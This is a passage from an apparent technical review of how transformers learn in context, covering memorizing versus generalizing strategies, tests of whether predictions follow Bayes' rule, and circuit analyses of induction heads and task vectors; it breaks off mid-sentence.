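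$$z_i(t) = \frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}\left(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right),$$

where $b_i$ measures how strongly the training data push on it and $\Lambda_i$ sets its speed. Combinations that affect many training prompts have a large $\Lambda_i$ and settle early, while those with a small one take much longer.

In the example, the inputs have 10 dimensions, the network has 110 weights, and each prompt contains 100 pairs. With 10 training prompts, the training error falls almost to zero while the error on new tasks rises. With 100 prompts, both errors fall. The formula closely reproduces both runs, including the differences between individual training sets. Theories for infinitely large networks average out those differences.

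This solves the problem of time but removes the distinction between tasks and documents. Every prompt in the model has its own task, so D and N are equal, and fitting 10 prompts means fitting 10 particular sequences. This is memorization in the ordinary sense of overfitting, which differs from storing urns that produce new documents at every step. The network in the small example also starts to overfit immediately, so it has no early period of generalization. The transience that Singh and colleagues observed requires at least two strategies that develop at different speeds, which makes theories of how induction heads form relevant here.

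### Complexity as a property of weights

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, study a full transformer without solving it exactly. They trained two-layer networks on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks, and on an unlimited supply. The task sets were nested so that one task belonged to all of them and they could compare every network on the same 512 sequences.

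They first looked for patterns in the outputs without naming any candidate rule. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the predictions of all the networks at all stages of training. The second direction lined up with the difference between memorizing and generalizing. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks' paths bent towards ridge regression before turning to the memorizing predictor. This partly answers the worry that researchers see two strategies because they test for only two. But the first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of the networks' behaviour.

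To explain the bend, Carroll and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights are partly redundant. A Bayesian learner over weights compares whole regions of weight settings, one of which might implement ridge regression and another the memorizing predictor. After n data points, the theory gives each region a score of approximately

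$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and the region with the lower score has the higher probability. Here L is the loss in the region, and $\lambda$ is its learning coefficient. The coefficient measures how precisely the weights have to be set: if many nearby settings work almost equally well, $\lambda$ is small. In an ordinary statistical model with d independent parameters it is d/2, the same factor that stands before log N in the urn calculation.

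Suppose, using invented numbers, that the memorizing region has a loss lower by 0.01 and a learning coefficient higher by 50. The simpler region is more probable until 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, at about 55,000 data points, and memorizing is more probable after that. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so a lasting advantage in loss eventually outweighs any difference in complexity.

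The learning coefficient is a better measure of complexity here than the length of a Python program because it is a property of the network's weights. Carroll and colleagues estimated it for their trained transformers and report that the results support the trade-off. But it is an assumption that actual training behaves like Bayesian learning. The theory describes a learner that weighs all possible parameter settings given n data points, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. The theory also doesn't convert n into training steps, so it gives the order in which the strategies should appear but not when the switch happens.

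### What the next-token loss rewards

"Simple" can describe the network's own rule or the conclusion it draws from a prompt. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* and the fitted log-odds formula concern the network's rule. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* is mainly about the conclusion.

Its argument starts from prequential coding, a compression method. A sender transmits a sequence one item at a time, and sender and receiver both update the same predictor after each item. An item to which the predictor gave probability p takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. The total is the next-token prediction loss summed over the sequence, so training a network to predict the next token also trains it to compress. The sooner a predictor learns the pattern in a sequence, the fewer items need many bits. Simple patterns take fewer examples to learn, so a good compressor tends to infer a simple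 model from its context.

The two urns from earlier, with red shares of 0.8 and 0.3, show what this leaves out. For a sequence of 8 red balls and 2 blue, the add-one rule uses 8.95 bits and the memorizing predictor uses 8.21. Memorizing saves 0.74 bits, but the receiver needs the list of urns to decode the sequence. If the list takes 64 bits to send and every sequence saves as much as this one, the total saving exceeds the length of the list after 87 sequences.

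The theory includes this cost as the complexity of the learner itself, and its conclusion about simplicity holds only when that complexity is low. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* relies on training over many different tasks to keep it low, because a learner then can't succeed by memorizing one data set. This safeguard is incomplete when there is a fixed list of D tasks, because next-token loss includes the 0.74 bits but not the 64, and so is lower for the memorizing predictor at every value of D. The objective can explain why networks learn to learn from their prompts. Something else must explain why they would learn the generalizing rule instead of a stored list, such as a corpus too small to reveal the list or a training process that finds the simpler rule first.

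## Prediction tests: whether the strategies follow Bayes' rule

Most attempts to unify these findings assume that each strategy is a form of Bayesian inference. If this is right, anyone who knows the prior can calculate the network's predictions, including its mistakes, in situations that never came up in training.

### Hidden concepts in documents

The idea goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why GPT-3 can continue a list such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", although it trained on ordinary documents. Their answer is that the sentences of a document share a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, and a model must infer the concept to predict later sentences. Given a prompt, the model infers what the examples have in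 common in the same way:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

The difficulty is that prompts don't look like documents. A biography of Einstein goes on to his occupation, not to Gandhi's nationality, so every jump between examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept $\theta^*$ still wins with enough examples if, for every wrong concept $\theta$,

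$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{separator}}.$$

The left side adds up how much the two concepts' predictions differ over the $k$ tokens of an example. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator before it. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding more unnatural starts or separators.

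The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, so it doesn't show what a real network does. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. But the transformer failed to learn from prompts that came from five new concepts, so it had acquired something like the memorizing predictor.

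Recurrent networks did better than transformers on this text, but they never learned to copy labels in the experiments of Chan and colleagues. This is probably because recurrent networks keep a small running summary of the prompt, which is enough to pick one of five stored concepts but not to look up an individual item.

### Comparison with an exact predictor

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) used problems for which the Bayesian prediction could be calculated. In one of them, the regression vectors had 10 components and came from two groups. The first component was always 3 in one group and −3 in the other, and the remaining components were random. The Bayesian predictor solves the problem for each group and averages the two solutions, weighted by how well each group fits the prompt.

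Panwar and colleagues collected the transformer's predictions for 20 new inputs and solved the resulting equations for the vector it was implicitly using. This vector was almost identical to the Bayesian weighted average at every prompt length. They conclude that a model doesn't need separate steps to recognize the type of task and solve it, since the weighted average does both at once.

They also tested whether transformers prefer simple functions when a short prompt fits several. With functions built from waves of different frequencies, the models preferred low frequencies only if those were more common in training, and preferred high frequencies when the training data contained more of them. The preference among functions that fit a prompt therefore seems to come from the training data, and is separate from any preference for simple strategies that develops during training.

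Panwar and colleagues also found departures from Bayesian prediction. Models trained on enough families of functions could handle families outside the training set, but did slightly worse on those inside it. In linear regression with 128 to 2,048 training tasks, models first matched ridge regression on new tasks, but later their predictions diverged from it. Panwar and colleagues called this "forgetting", and it is an early observation of transience.

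### Which prior counts as Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues called generalization "non-Bayesian" because they took the training distribution as the prior, which makes only the memorizing predictor optimal. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the generalizing predictor is equally Bayesian if the prior is the distribution from which the training tasks were drawn. They argue that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

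Much of this dispute is about what "Bayesian" means, but the broader usage makes the claim harder to test. A prior chosen after seeing a network's predictions can fit almost any sensible behaviour, so a serious test has to fix the prior in advance or check a property that holds under every prior.

### A reference known before the test

Feder and Urbanke fix the prior in advance. Their reference predictor, "informed Bayes", uses the family of sources and the distribution of their parameters, but not the parameters that generated the current sequence. This is the generalizing predictor, derived for sources in which one part of a sequence helps to predict another.

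In nearly all these experiments, every training sequence comes from a source with new parameters, so memorizing sources would not help, and informed Bayes has the lowest possible training loss. The experiments therefore measure how closely a network follows Bayes' rule when doing so minimizes training loss. They can't show a competition between generalizing and memorizing.

The one exception is a pair of models trained on coin tosses. One model saw only coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and the other saw coins of every bias. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For the two corresponding Bayesian predictors, the difference was 2.290 bits. The first model has a fixed list of tasks, but the list contains only two numbers, which are easy to store.

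The other sources are Markov chains with up to 64 symbols. In the product source, each symbol stands for a pair of values between 1 and 8, and each value follows its own chain. A predictor that uses this structure must estimate 112 free numbers instead of 4,032. In the shared-base source, every row of the transition matrix is a distorted copy of one unknown list of symbol frequencies, so seeing what follows one symbol helps predict what follows the others. In the uniform-base source, the rows share no unknown list.

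Two-layer transformers came close to informed Bayes on the product source when the table linking symbols to pairs was the same in all sequences. Feder and Urbanke then used 16 symbols and drew a new table for every sequence, so that a model had to infer from the sequence itself which symbols belonged together. Informed Bayes averages over all 259,459,200 distinct tables. The following losses are in excess of a predictor that knows the source exactly:

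| Predictor | Excess loss after 1,024 symbols (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Informed Bayes | 0.038 |

The two-layer models did no better than a predictor that ignores the pairs, while the eight-layer models recovered most of the hidden structure. The eight-layer models also trained on four times as many sequences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of the additional training.

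In the mixture of three families described earlier, where the model must infer the family from the context, four-layer models predicted better than two-layer models even with equal training. After four symbols, the two-layer models were about 0.02 bits worse than informed Bayes, roughly four to eight times the gap for the four-layer models.

### Predicting a network's mistakes

Training rewards close agreement with informed Bayes on familiar sources, so this agreement is limited evidence that a network would behave like informed Bayes elsewhere. Feder and Urbanke therefore also used sources that violate the training assumptions, where informed Bayes makes errors whose size they can calculate.

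For one test they took transformers trained on the product source with a fixed table and secretly relabelled the 64 symbols. Under the old table, the two values in each pair no longer move independently. A predictor limited to two independent chains is then left with an excess loss, however long the context, of

$$H(a_{t+1}\mid a_t) + H(b_{t+1}\mid b_t) - H(a_{t+1},\,b_{t+1}\mid a_t,\,b_t).$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two values in the pair at step $t$, and $H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode a value. For sources that concentrate on a few transitions, the limit is 2.237 bits, and the transformer's excess loss after 1,024 symbols was 2.309 bits. Most of the difference comes from the finite context, since informed Bayes was still at 2.299 bits on the same sequences.

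Another test gave one or both chains in the product source a new transition matrix after 256 symbols. Informed Bayes keeps updating as if nothing had changed, and two new matrices should raise its loss by exactly twice as much as one. At 1,024 symbols, the predicted extra loss with two new matrices was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The doubling confirms that the transformer kept the chains apart, but the transformer's loss also matched that of informed Bayes in size before and after the change, which is better evidence of Bayesian prediction.

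Two further tests use sources from the training families and isolate a single ability. When a symbol appears for the first time, the context contains no example of what follows it. In the shared-base source, a predictor can still use the other rows, and eight-layer transformers came within 0.015 bits of informed Bayes in every condition. For the most concentrated sources, after 64 symbols, a predictor based on symbol counts alone was 0.211 bits worse than informed Bayes, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse. In the uniform-base source, the other rows don't help predict what follows the new symbol, and the transformer correctly gave all symbols almost the same probability.

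The last test concerns copying, which here means raising the probability of whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. To measure its value, Feder and Urbanke trained a second transformer on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn frequencies but not copying. If all rows are identical, order carries no information, and looking for it slightly increased the loss of both informed Bayes and the transformer trained on ordered sequences. With moderately concentrated rows, using the order lowered the transformer's loss by 0.263 bits after 64 symbols and that of informed Bayes by 0.262, each with a standard error of about 0.03.

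These results make it hard to argue that the transformers merely imitate Bayesian predictions on familiar inputs. But the models had at most 26 million weights, and Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that equal losses don't prove that a network computes a posterior internally.

### A property shared by all priors

Nobody knows the prior of a commercial language model. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested the martingale property, which every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information. For any $k$,

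$$p(s_{T+1}=z\mid s_{1:T}) = p(s_{T+k}=z\mid s_{1:T}).$$

After ten draws from an urn, the eleventh ball and the twentieth are equally likely to be red, because imagining the balls in between adds no information about the urn.

The add-one rule has this property. After 8 red balls and 2 blue, it gives red a probability of 0.75. If we draw the next ball from that prediction and update the rule, its prediction rises to 10/13 with probability 0.75 and falls to 9/13 with probability 0.25, so the average is still exactly 0.75. A rule that counts only the last five balls fails the test. Suppose the oldest of the five is red and the others are blue, so the rule gives red a probability of 0.2. If we again draw the next ball from the rule's prediction, it replaces the old red ball in the count. The new prediction is 0.2 if the drawn ball is red and 0 if it is blue, which averages to 0.04.

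A predictor is exchangeable if it gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability. De Finetti's theorem states that, for sequences that can continue indefinitely, a predictor is exchangeable exactly when it is Bayesian under some prior. All exchangeable predictors have the martingale property, so a predictor that violates it isn't Bayesian under any prior. Having the property is some evidence that a predictor is Bayesian but doesn't prove it, because some predictors that aren't exchangeable also have the property.

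Falck and colleagues gave models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families 50 coin tosses and had them repeatedly generate 25 or 100 more. They compared the averages and correlations in these continuations with those of a Bayesian predictor. Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Violations were more common with 100 tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease.

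Such violations matter in practice. For example, if a company used a language model to fill in the missing patients in a drug trial, the predicted result could depend on the order in which the model generated them.

Long continuations exaggerate departures from Bayes' rule, as Falck and colleagues recognize. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore rely mainly on short continuations, and the failures on those are good evidence that these models, all from 2023 or earlier, aren't exactly Bayesian. But the test doesn't measure how much this worsens the models' predictions.

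### The cost of a violation

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this evidence but propose to measure violations by their effect on the loss. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction for a set of examples, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0.$$

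The term $J$ measures how much worse a model predicts when it uses a single order instead of averaging over orders, and it is zero for an exchangeable predictor. A model can therefore fail the martingale test and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian one.

After 256 coin tosses, two Qwen2.5 language models with 7 and 14 billion weights had excess losses of 0.020 and 0.011 bits relative to the Bayesian predictor. These gaps are small, but they are several times the loss of about 0.003 bits per toss that an exact Bayesian predictor would itself have at that point from not knowing the coin's bias. With four symbols instead of two, the models' excess losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The smaller model was much further from the Bayesian prediction in a regression task, with a gap of 0.131 bits after 100 pairs.

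Chlon and colleagues tested whether simple counting might explain the results equally well, since after 256 tosses the observed frequencies and the Bayesian prediction are nearly the same. They found the models closer to the Bayesian prediction. The difference was largest in short contexts, where simple counting gives a probability of zero to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet, while the models don't. This rules out simple counting, but other methods of smoothing the counts would also avoid zeros.

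Other researchers treat Bayesian behaviour as an approximation they can improve. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that encourages order-independent predictions and filters out generated data that violate the Bayesian assumption. Networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction come closer to the ideal without reaching it. *Position* (2025), a paper on such networks, reports that their predictions become slightly too narrow over the first few self-generated steps and then stabilize. Panwar and colleagues' regression transformers predicted equally well regardless of the order of the examples. So the violations in language models may come more from their varied training data, where order usually matters, than from the transformer architecture.

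### Recovering the implied prior

Even if a network's predictions for the next item match Bayes' rule perfectly, they don't show what it has inferred about the task. A predicted probability of 0.5 for red fits both an urn that is certainly half red and one that is equally likely to be all red or all blue. Over several draws, the first would produce a mixed sequence and the second a single colour.

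Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this difference to recover a network's prior and posterior. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, extends a prompt with the network's own predictions and estimates the task from the completed sequence. For an urn, the estimate is the share of each colour. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over tasks, which is the implied posterior for that prompt. Starting from an empty prompt gives the implied prior.

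For a transformer trained on coins of every bias, both distributions closely matched the exact ones. Aswadi and colleagues then trained transformers on fixed lists of urns, regression vectors and Markov chains. With few tasks, the implied prior was concentrated on the training tasks. With more tasks, the implied posterior moved towards that of the generalizing predictor. At intermediate numbers of tasks, it approached the generalizing posterior early in training and the memorizing one later. The diversity threshold and transience therefore also appear in the implied posterior. For urns with prompts of 16 balls, the posterior showed the threshold even though comparing predictions did not.

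When a transformer trained on eight regression tasks received a prompt from a new task, its implied posterior matched neither the memorizing predictor's nor the generalizing predictor's. The network may follow some other rule on unfamiliar tasks, or the method may have failed. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell which, because the method is valid only if the network's own continuations are at least approximately exchangeable in the long run (or meet a similar condition for Markov chains). Nobody has yet been able to verify this for a trained transformer, and in the language models that Falck and colleagues tested, the continuations often violated a related condition.

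## Circuits: how each strategy is computed inside the network

Outputs alone can't show how a network arrives at a prediction, so researchers also change its internals and measure the effect. In small transformers, they have found the parts that compute the main in-context strategies, as well as a hybrid strategy that earlier comparisons had not included. Some of these strategies share parts, so the usual description of them as competing is incomplete.

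### Tracing circuits by removing connections

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits for all four Markov-chain rules in two-layer transformers trained on chains with 10 states. Each layer had one attention head, an attention unit with its own weights. Larger models have many heads per layer.

Every part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any later part is a sum of vectors from known sources. Gibson and colleagues treat each contribution as a connection between two parts. They also split attention into queries, keys and values. Attention compares the query, a vector from the current position, with the keys of earlier positions, and collects the values of those that match. This method gives 23 connections in the network.

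To test a connection, Gibson and colleagues ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded the vector that passed along it. They then ran the network again with that vector replaced by its average over those sequences. This replacement, called ablation, removes everything specific to one sequence. They judged a connection more important the more its ablation changed the predictions. They kept the important connections, removed all the others at once, and then added or dropped single connections to check that the remaining circuit was sufficient and had no unnecessary parts.

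| Rule | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Attention averages the states in the context, and the MLP turns the average into a prediction | Not needed |
| Unigram retrieval | Attention averages the states, and the MLP combines the average with the current state | The MLP helps to look up the stored chain |
| Bigram inference | Attention copies the previous state to each position | Attention finds the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state and collects the states there |
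| Bigram retrieval | Attention copies the previous state to each position, and the MLP encodes each pair | Attention averages the encoded pairs, and the MLP decodes the average together with the current state |

The attention patterns and the predictions changed at the same points in training and at the same numbers of chains. For example, attention to the previous state rose sharply when a network began to use bigrams. This supports the division into four phases with evidence that doesn't depend on comparing outputs.

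The circuits were clearest far from the boundaries between phases. Gibson and colleagues traced the memorizing circuits with 32 chains and the generalizing ones with 1,024. With 64 or 128 chains, the traced circuit for bigram retrieval performed poorly on its own, and recovering the network's performance required many more connections.

### The statistical induction head

The circuit for bigram inference is a statistical induction head. In the first layer, attention copies each state to the next position, so each position holds its own state and the previous one. In the second layer, the query contains the current state and the keys contain the previous states. In the context a b a b a b a b a, used earlier to compare the four rules, the current state is a, so the query matches the four positions where b follows a, and they share the attention. Averaging the states at those positions gives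 b a probability of 1. A later MLP can adjust this raw frequency to the add-one estimate of 0.83.

An induction head needs two attention layers because the first must record what preceded each position before the second can search for "positions preceded by a". In the networks that Gibson and colleagues traced, the queries, keys and values all passed through the first-layer MLP. The standard description of an induction head doesn't require this, but the operation is the same in both versions.

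### The task recognition head

Bigram retrieval uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, averages these vectors over the context, and decodes the result:

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(s_T, \varphi).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the encoding by the first MLP, $\psi$ is the decoding by the second, and $\varphi$ is the task vector, an internal summary of which chain the context comes from.

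The encoding has to be nonlinear. The context a b a b a b a b a switches state at all eight steps, while a a a b b b b a a switches at only two. If the code for a pair were just the sum of one vector for the first state and one for the second, both contexts would have the same average, because in both of them a and b each come first in four pairs and second in four. The average would depend on how often each state occurs but not on their order. The averages differ if the MLP gives each kind of pair its own code, which attention alone can't do.

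To test whether the task vector determines which chain the network retrieves, Gibson and colleagues transplanted it. They ran the network on a sequence from chain A and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran it on a sequence from chain B, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. The network predicted the next state according to chain A's transition matrix, applied to the current state of the sequence from B. So the task vector carries the identity of the chain, while the current state reaches the decoder by another path. The same experiment worked for unigram retrieval with the output of the first attention layer. It also worked with 64 and 128 chains, where the traced circuit was less clean.

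Task vectors from different chains formed diffuse clouds early in training and separate clusters later. Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information the vector carried about which chain had produced the sequence. The estimates rose during training towards the maximum of $\log_2 D$ bits for $D$ chains, which is 5 bits for 32 chains. The vector could hold either the transition frequencies of the context or the posterior probabilities of the stored chains. Tests with linear decoders favoured the posterior probabilities, at least when the number of chains was small for the width of the network.

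Gibson and colleagues found that the task recognition head can both memorize and generalize, so generalizing is not unique to the induction head. They built a simplified network with no induction head and a task vector whose length they could choose. A vector of about $m^2$ numbers, 100 in this case, has room for every transition frequency in the context. With a vector of that length and a very large number of training chains, the network came close to bigram inference on both old and new chains. With few training chains, it memorized them, even though the vector had room for the frequencies.

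The full transformer behaved similarly when Gibson and colleagues made an induction head impossible by forcing the second layer to attend equally to all positions. All four phases still appeared once the residual stream was about 100 numbers wide, compared with 64 in their standard networks. A circuit diagram alone therefore doesn't show whether a network will generalize, because that also depends on vector size and training data.

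### The geometry of task vectors

The decoding tests suggest that a task vector represents a probability for each stored task. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, worked out how the residual stream represents these probabilities. They trained transformers on urns with six colours (which they describe as biased dice), six-dimensional regression, and six-state Markov chains.

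They define the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average residual stream on long contexts from task $k$, minus the average over all tasks. For a shorter context, the residual stream $h$ in the middle layers was close to

$$h \approx \mu + \sum_{k} \beta_k\, \theta_k + \nu,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu$ depends only on the current symbol, and the coefficients $\beta_k$ are positive and add up to 1. With three training tasks, the task vectors are the corners of a triangle. The network starts near the centre and moves towards the right corner as the context grows. Its position closely followed the exact posterior probabilities of the three tasks. This is the memorizing predictor's list of weights, written as a point in space.

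Yan and colleagues then replaced the coefficients with random ones and compared the network's output with the corresponding mixture of the three tasks. The KL divergence from this mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for urns. The match wasn't perfect, but the coefficients clearly affect the predictions.

Describing every possible urn with six colours takes five numbers, but a triangle has only two dimensions. A network must therefore also use directions outside the triangle's plane to handle new urns accurately. To see which directions networks use, Yan and colleagues trained them on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare ones. The network's response to a new task lay largely in the triangle's plane when there were few rare tasks, but was almost perpendicular to it when there were many.

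However, a random direction in a 128-dimensional space is also nearly perpendicular to any given plane. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Yan and colleagues removed either the plane of the common tasks or a small set of perpendicular directions, which they had found by optimizing on data from the rare tasks. The table shows how much each removal raised the loss, as a percentage of the improvement from the context.

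| Setting | Common-task plane removed: common tasks | Common-task plane removed: new tasks | Perpendicular directions removed: common tasks | Perpendicular directions removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 211 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Markov chains | 132 | 13 | 2 | 100 |
| Regression | 84 | −1 | 3 | 85 |

Each removal destroyed one ability and left the other almost intact. Removing the same number of random directions had little effect. A single network can therefore hold both strategies and use mainly one or the other, depending on the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for this, because it doesn't let a strategy's weight change from prompt to prompt. But the training data here differ from the usual design. The rare tasks made up a tenth of the sequences, so a network could lower its training loss by handling prompts that didn't fit the three common tasks.

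Yan and colleagues say the perpendicular directions show where the computation takes place but don't yet explain how it works. They also found a task without usable task vectors, in which each hidden task was a string of balanced brackets scattered among random symbols. To predict the next bracket, the network had to keep track of the whole string so far, and no short summary of the context was enough. Task vectors seem to require a task whose evidence can be added up piece by piece, as with balls drawn from an urn.

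### Why the induction head forms suddenly

When a network moves from unigram to bigram inference, its loss stays nearly constant for a long time and then drops sharply. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer. In random Markov chains no state is special, so the weights for different states should develop alike. Large matrices in the attention layers therefore reduce to single numbers. The simplified network trains on new chains at every step, so it can't memorize them.

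Early in training, the model's attention is uniform, and it predicts from unigram frequencies. Its later behavior depends on two numbers. The first, $\delta$, measures how strongly the first layer attends to the immediately preceding position. The second, $\beta$, measures how strongly the second layer attends to positions whose recorded previous state matches the current state. An induction head requires both to be large.

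A rough calculation suggests that neither number helps without the other, so that the loss depends only on their product. The network would then start at a point where the loss is flat, and it could lower the loss just as well by making both numbers negative, which doesn't produce an induction head. A more careful calculation shows that two weak statistical biases push both numbers in the positive direction:

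$$\frac{d\beta}{dN} \approx \frac{I \log T}{3T}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dN} \approx \frac{F}{3T}, \qquad F = \frac{m-1}{m^2+m}.$$

$I$ is a positive constant that depends on how the chains are drawn.

The bias in $\delta$ arises because random chains return to the same state after two steps slightly more often than chance. With 10 states, the average probability of returning is about 10.8% instead of 10%, so the state before the current one is a slightly better guess for the next state than a random state. Attending to the previous position therefore improves prediction before the second layer uses it.

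The bias in $\beta$ arises because the first layer gives each position the average of all the states up to that point. Suppose b often follows a. At a position with a b, an a has probably just occurred, so the average there contains slightly more a than elsewhere. If the current state is a, giving more attention to positions whose average has a high share of a therefore slightly favours b. The effect at position $i$ is only about $1/i$, but over the whole context the effects add up to about $\log T$.

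Both numbers grow steadily while the loss hardly changes. Once they reach about 1, the exponential function in attention amplifies them, and the loss drops sharply. The induction head therefore forms gradually at first, although its formation looks sudden on the loss curve.

Since $\beta$ grows faster, it sets the formation time. Ordinary training includes predictions at every position, so the speed has to be averaged over all context lengths up to T. This gives a formation time proportional to

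$$\frac{2T}{(\log T)^2}.$$

Lengthening the context from 256 to 1,024 states should therefore make the induction head take about 2.6 times as long to form.

Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by removing one of the biases. After generating each sequence, they redrew its second-to-last state at random. This eliminated the tendency to return after two steps but preserved the long-range statistics. The theory predicts that $\beta$ will still grow in proportion to training time, while $\delta$ will grow with the square of training time, because $\delta$ now depends on $\beta$ to start growing. Both predictions held in the simplified network.

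The formation-time formula also held in a less restricted transformer trained by plain gradient descent. It failed with AdamW, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's updates. With AdamW and ordinary training, the formation time hardly depended on context length. The formula also failed with rotary position encodings, a common way to represent the order of tokens. The transformers in which Gibson and colleagues traced the four circuits used both AdamW and rotary encodings. The theory gives a convincing reason why an induction head forms and why the loss drops suddenly, but its timing formula applies only to a narrow set of networks.

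### A hybrid of copying and remembering

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the final strategy in the classification task partly copies a label from the prompt and partly recalls one from the weights. Researchers had usually described transience in this task as a switch from copying to recall. The team trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on 12,800 handwritten characters, with 20 images of each. Each prompt held two labelled images and a query, and one of the labelled images always showed the same character as the query.

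Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and Y always has label 25. If a test prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network must then label X, it outputs 25 if it copies from the prompt and 24 if it relies on the labels it stored in training. The network copied early in training and used stored labels later. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

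But when neither X nor its label appeared in the prompt, the network gave the right answer only 0.08% of the time, even after very long training. When X's label, 24, appeared with a different character, the network chose it over the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, in which the network uses a stored association to choose among the labels in the prompt.

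This matters for the behavioural comparisons described earlier, because the strategy that replaced copying in this network could look like pure memorization in any test where the right label is in the prompt. It differs from both the memorizing predictor, which ignores the labels in the prompt, and the generalizing predictor.

### Shared parts

In the hybrid strategy, heads in the second layer attend from the query to its stored label, wherever that label appears in the prompt, and copy it to the output. This strategy needs only one layer, and Singh and colleagues confirmed that a one-layer network learns it equally well. But their two-layer network relied heavily on its first layer. When they removed the first layer's influence on the second layer's keys, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

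The hybrid strategy seems to have taken over part of the circuit for copying. In both strategies, the second layer finds the label position that matches the query and copies the label. For copying, the first layer attaches each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can find the label whose image matches the query. In the hybrid strategy, the first layer attends to the label itself instead of the image before it.

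Singh and colleagues showed that the switch between strategies took place almost entirely in the first layer, while the supposed induction heads in the second layer remained in use. They combined the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from each earlier stage. After the initial period, the combined network behaved almost exactly as the original had at that earlier stage, including the rise and fall of copying. When they froze the first layer at one stage and let the second layer continue through its later stages, the behaviour stopped changing.

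### How the strategies help and hinder each other

A strategy can be easier to learn when it shares part of its circuit with another strategy. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with freshly assigned labels, where only copying works, and it learned very slowly. When they gave it the second layer as it stood at the end of the ordinary training run, it learned to copy quickly. So copying was easier to learn from data that also allowed another strategy than from data that required copying.

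But that second layer came from a network that had once copied, so it might have kept some trace of copying. In a stricter test, Singh and colleagues took the second layer from a network trained only on sequences that the hybrid strategy could solve and copying could not. Layers taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences still helped a new network learn to copy. Earlier layers didn't help, and neither did later ones, which had presumably become too specialized.

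The hybrid strategy seems to help copying develop more than the reverse. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous position, copying never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed at about the usual pace, so it does not need copying to develop first.

The strategies also compete. A network that had thoroughly learned the hybrid strategy didn't start copying when it was switched to data that allowed copying. If the network had only partly learned the hybrid strategy, copying appeared for a while and then faded. Singh and colleagues call this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

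They summarize their explanation in a small model with four vectors, trained by gradient descent on the loss

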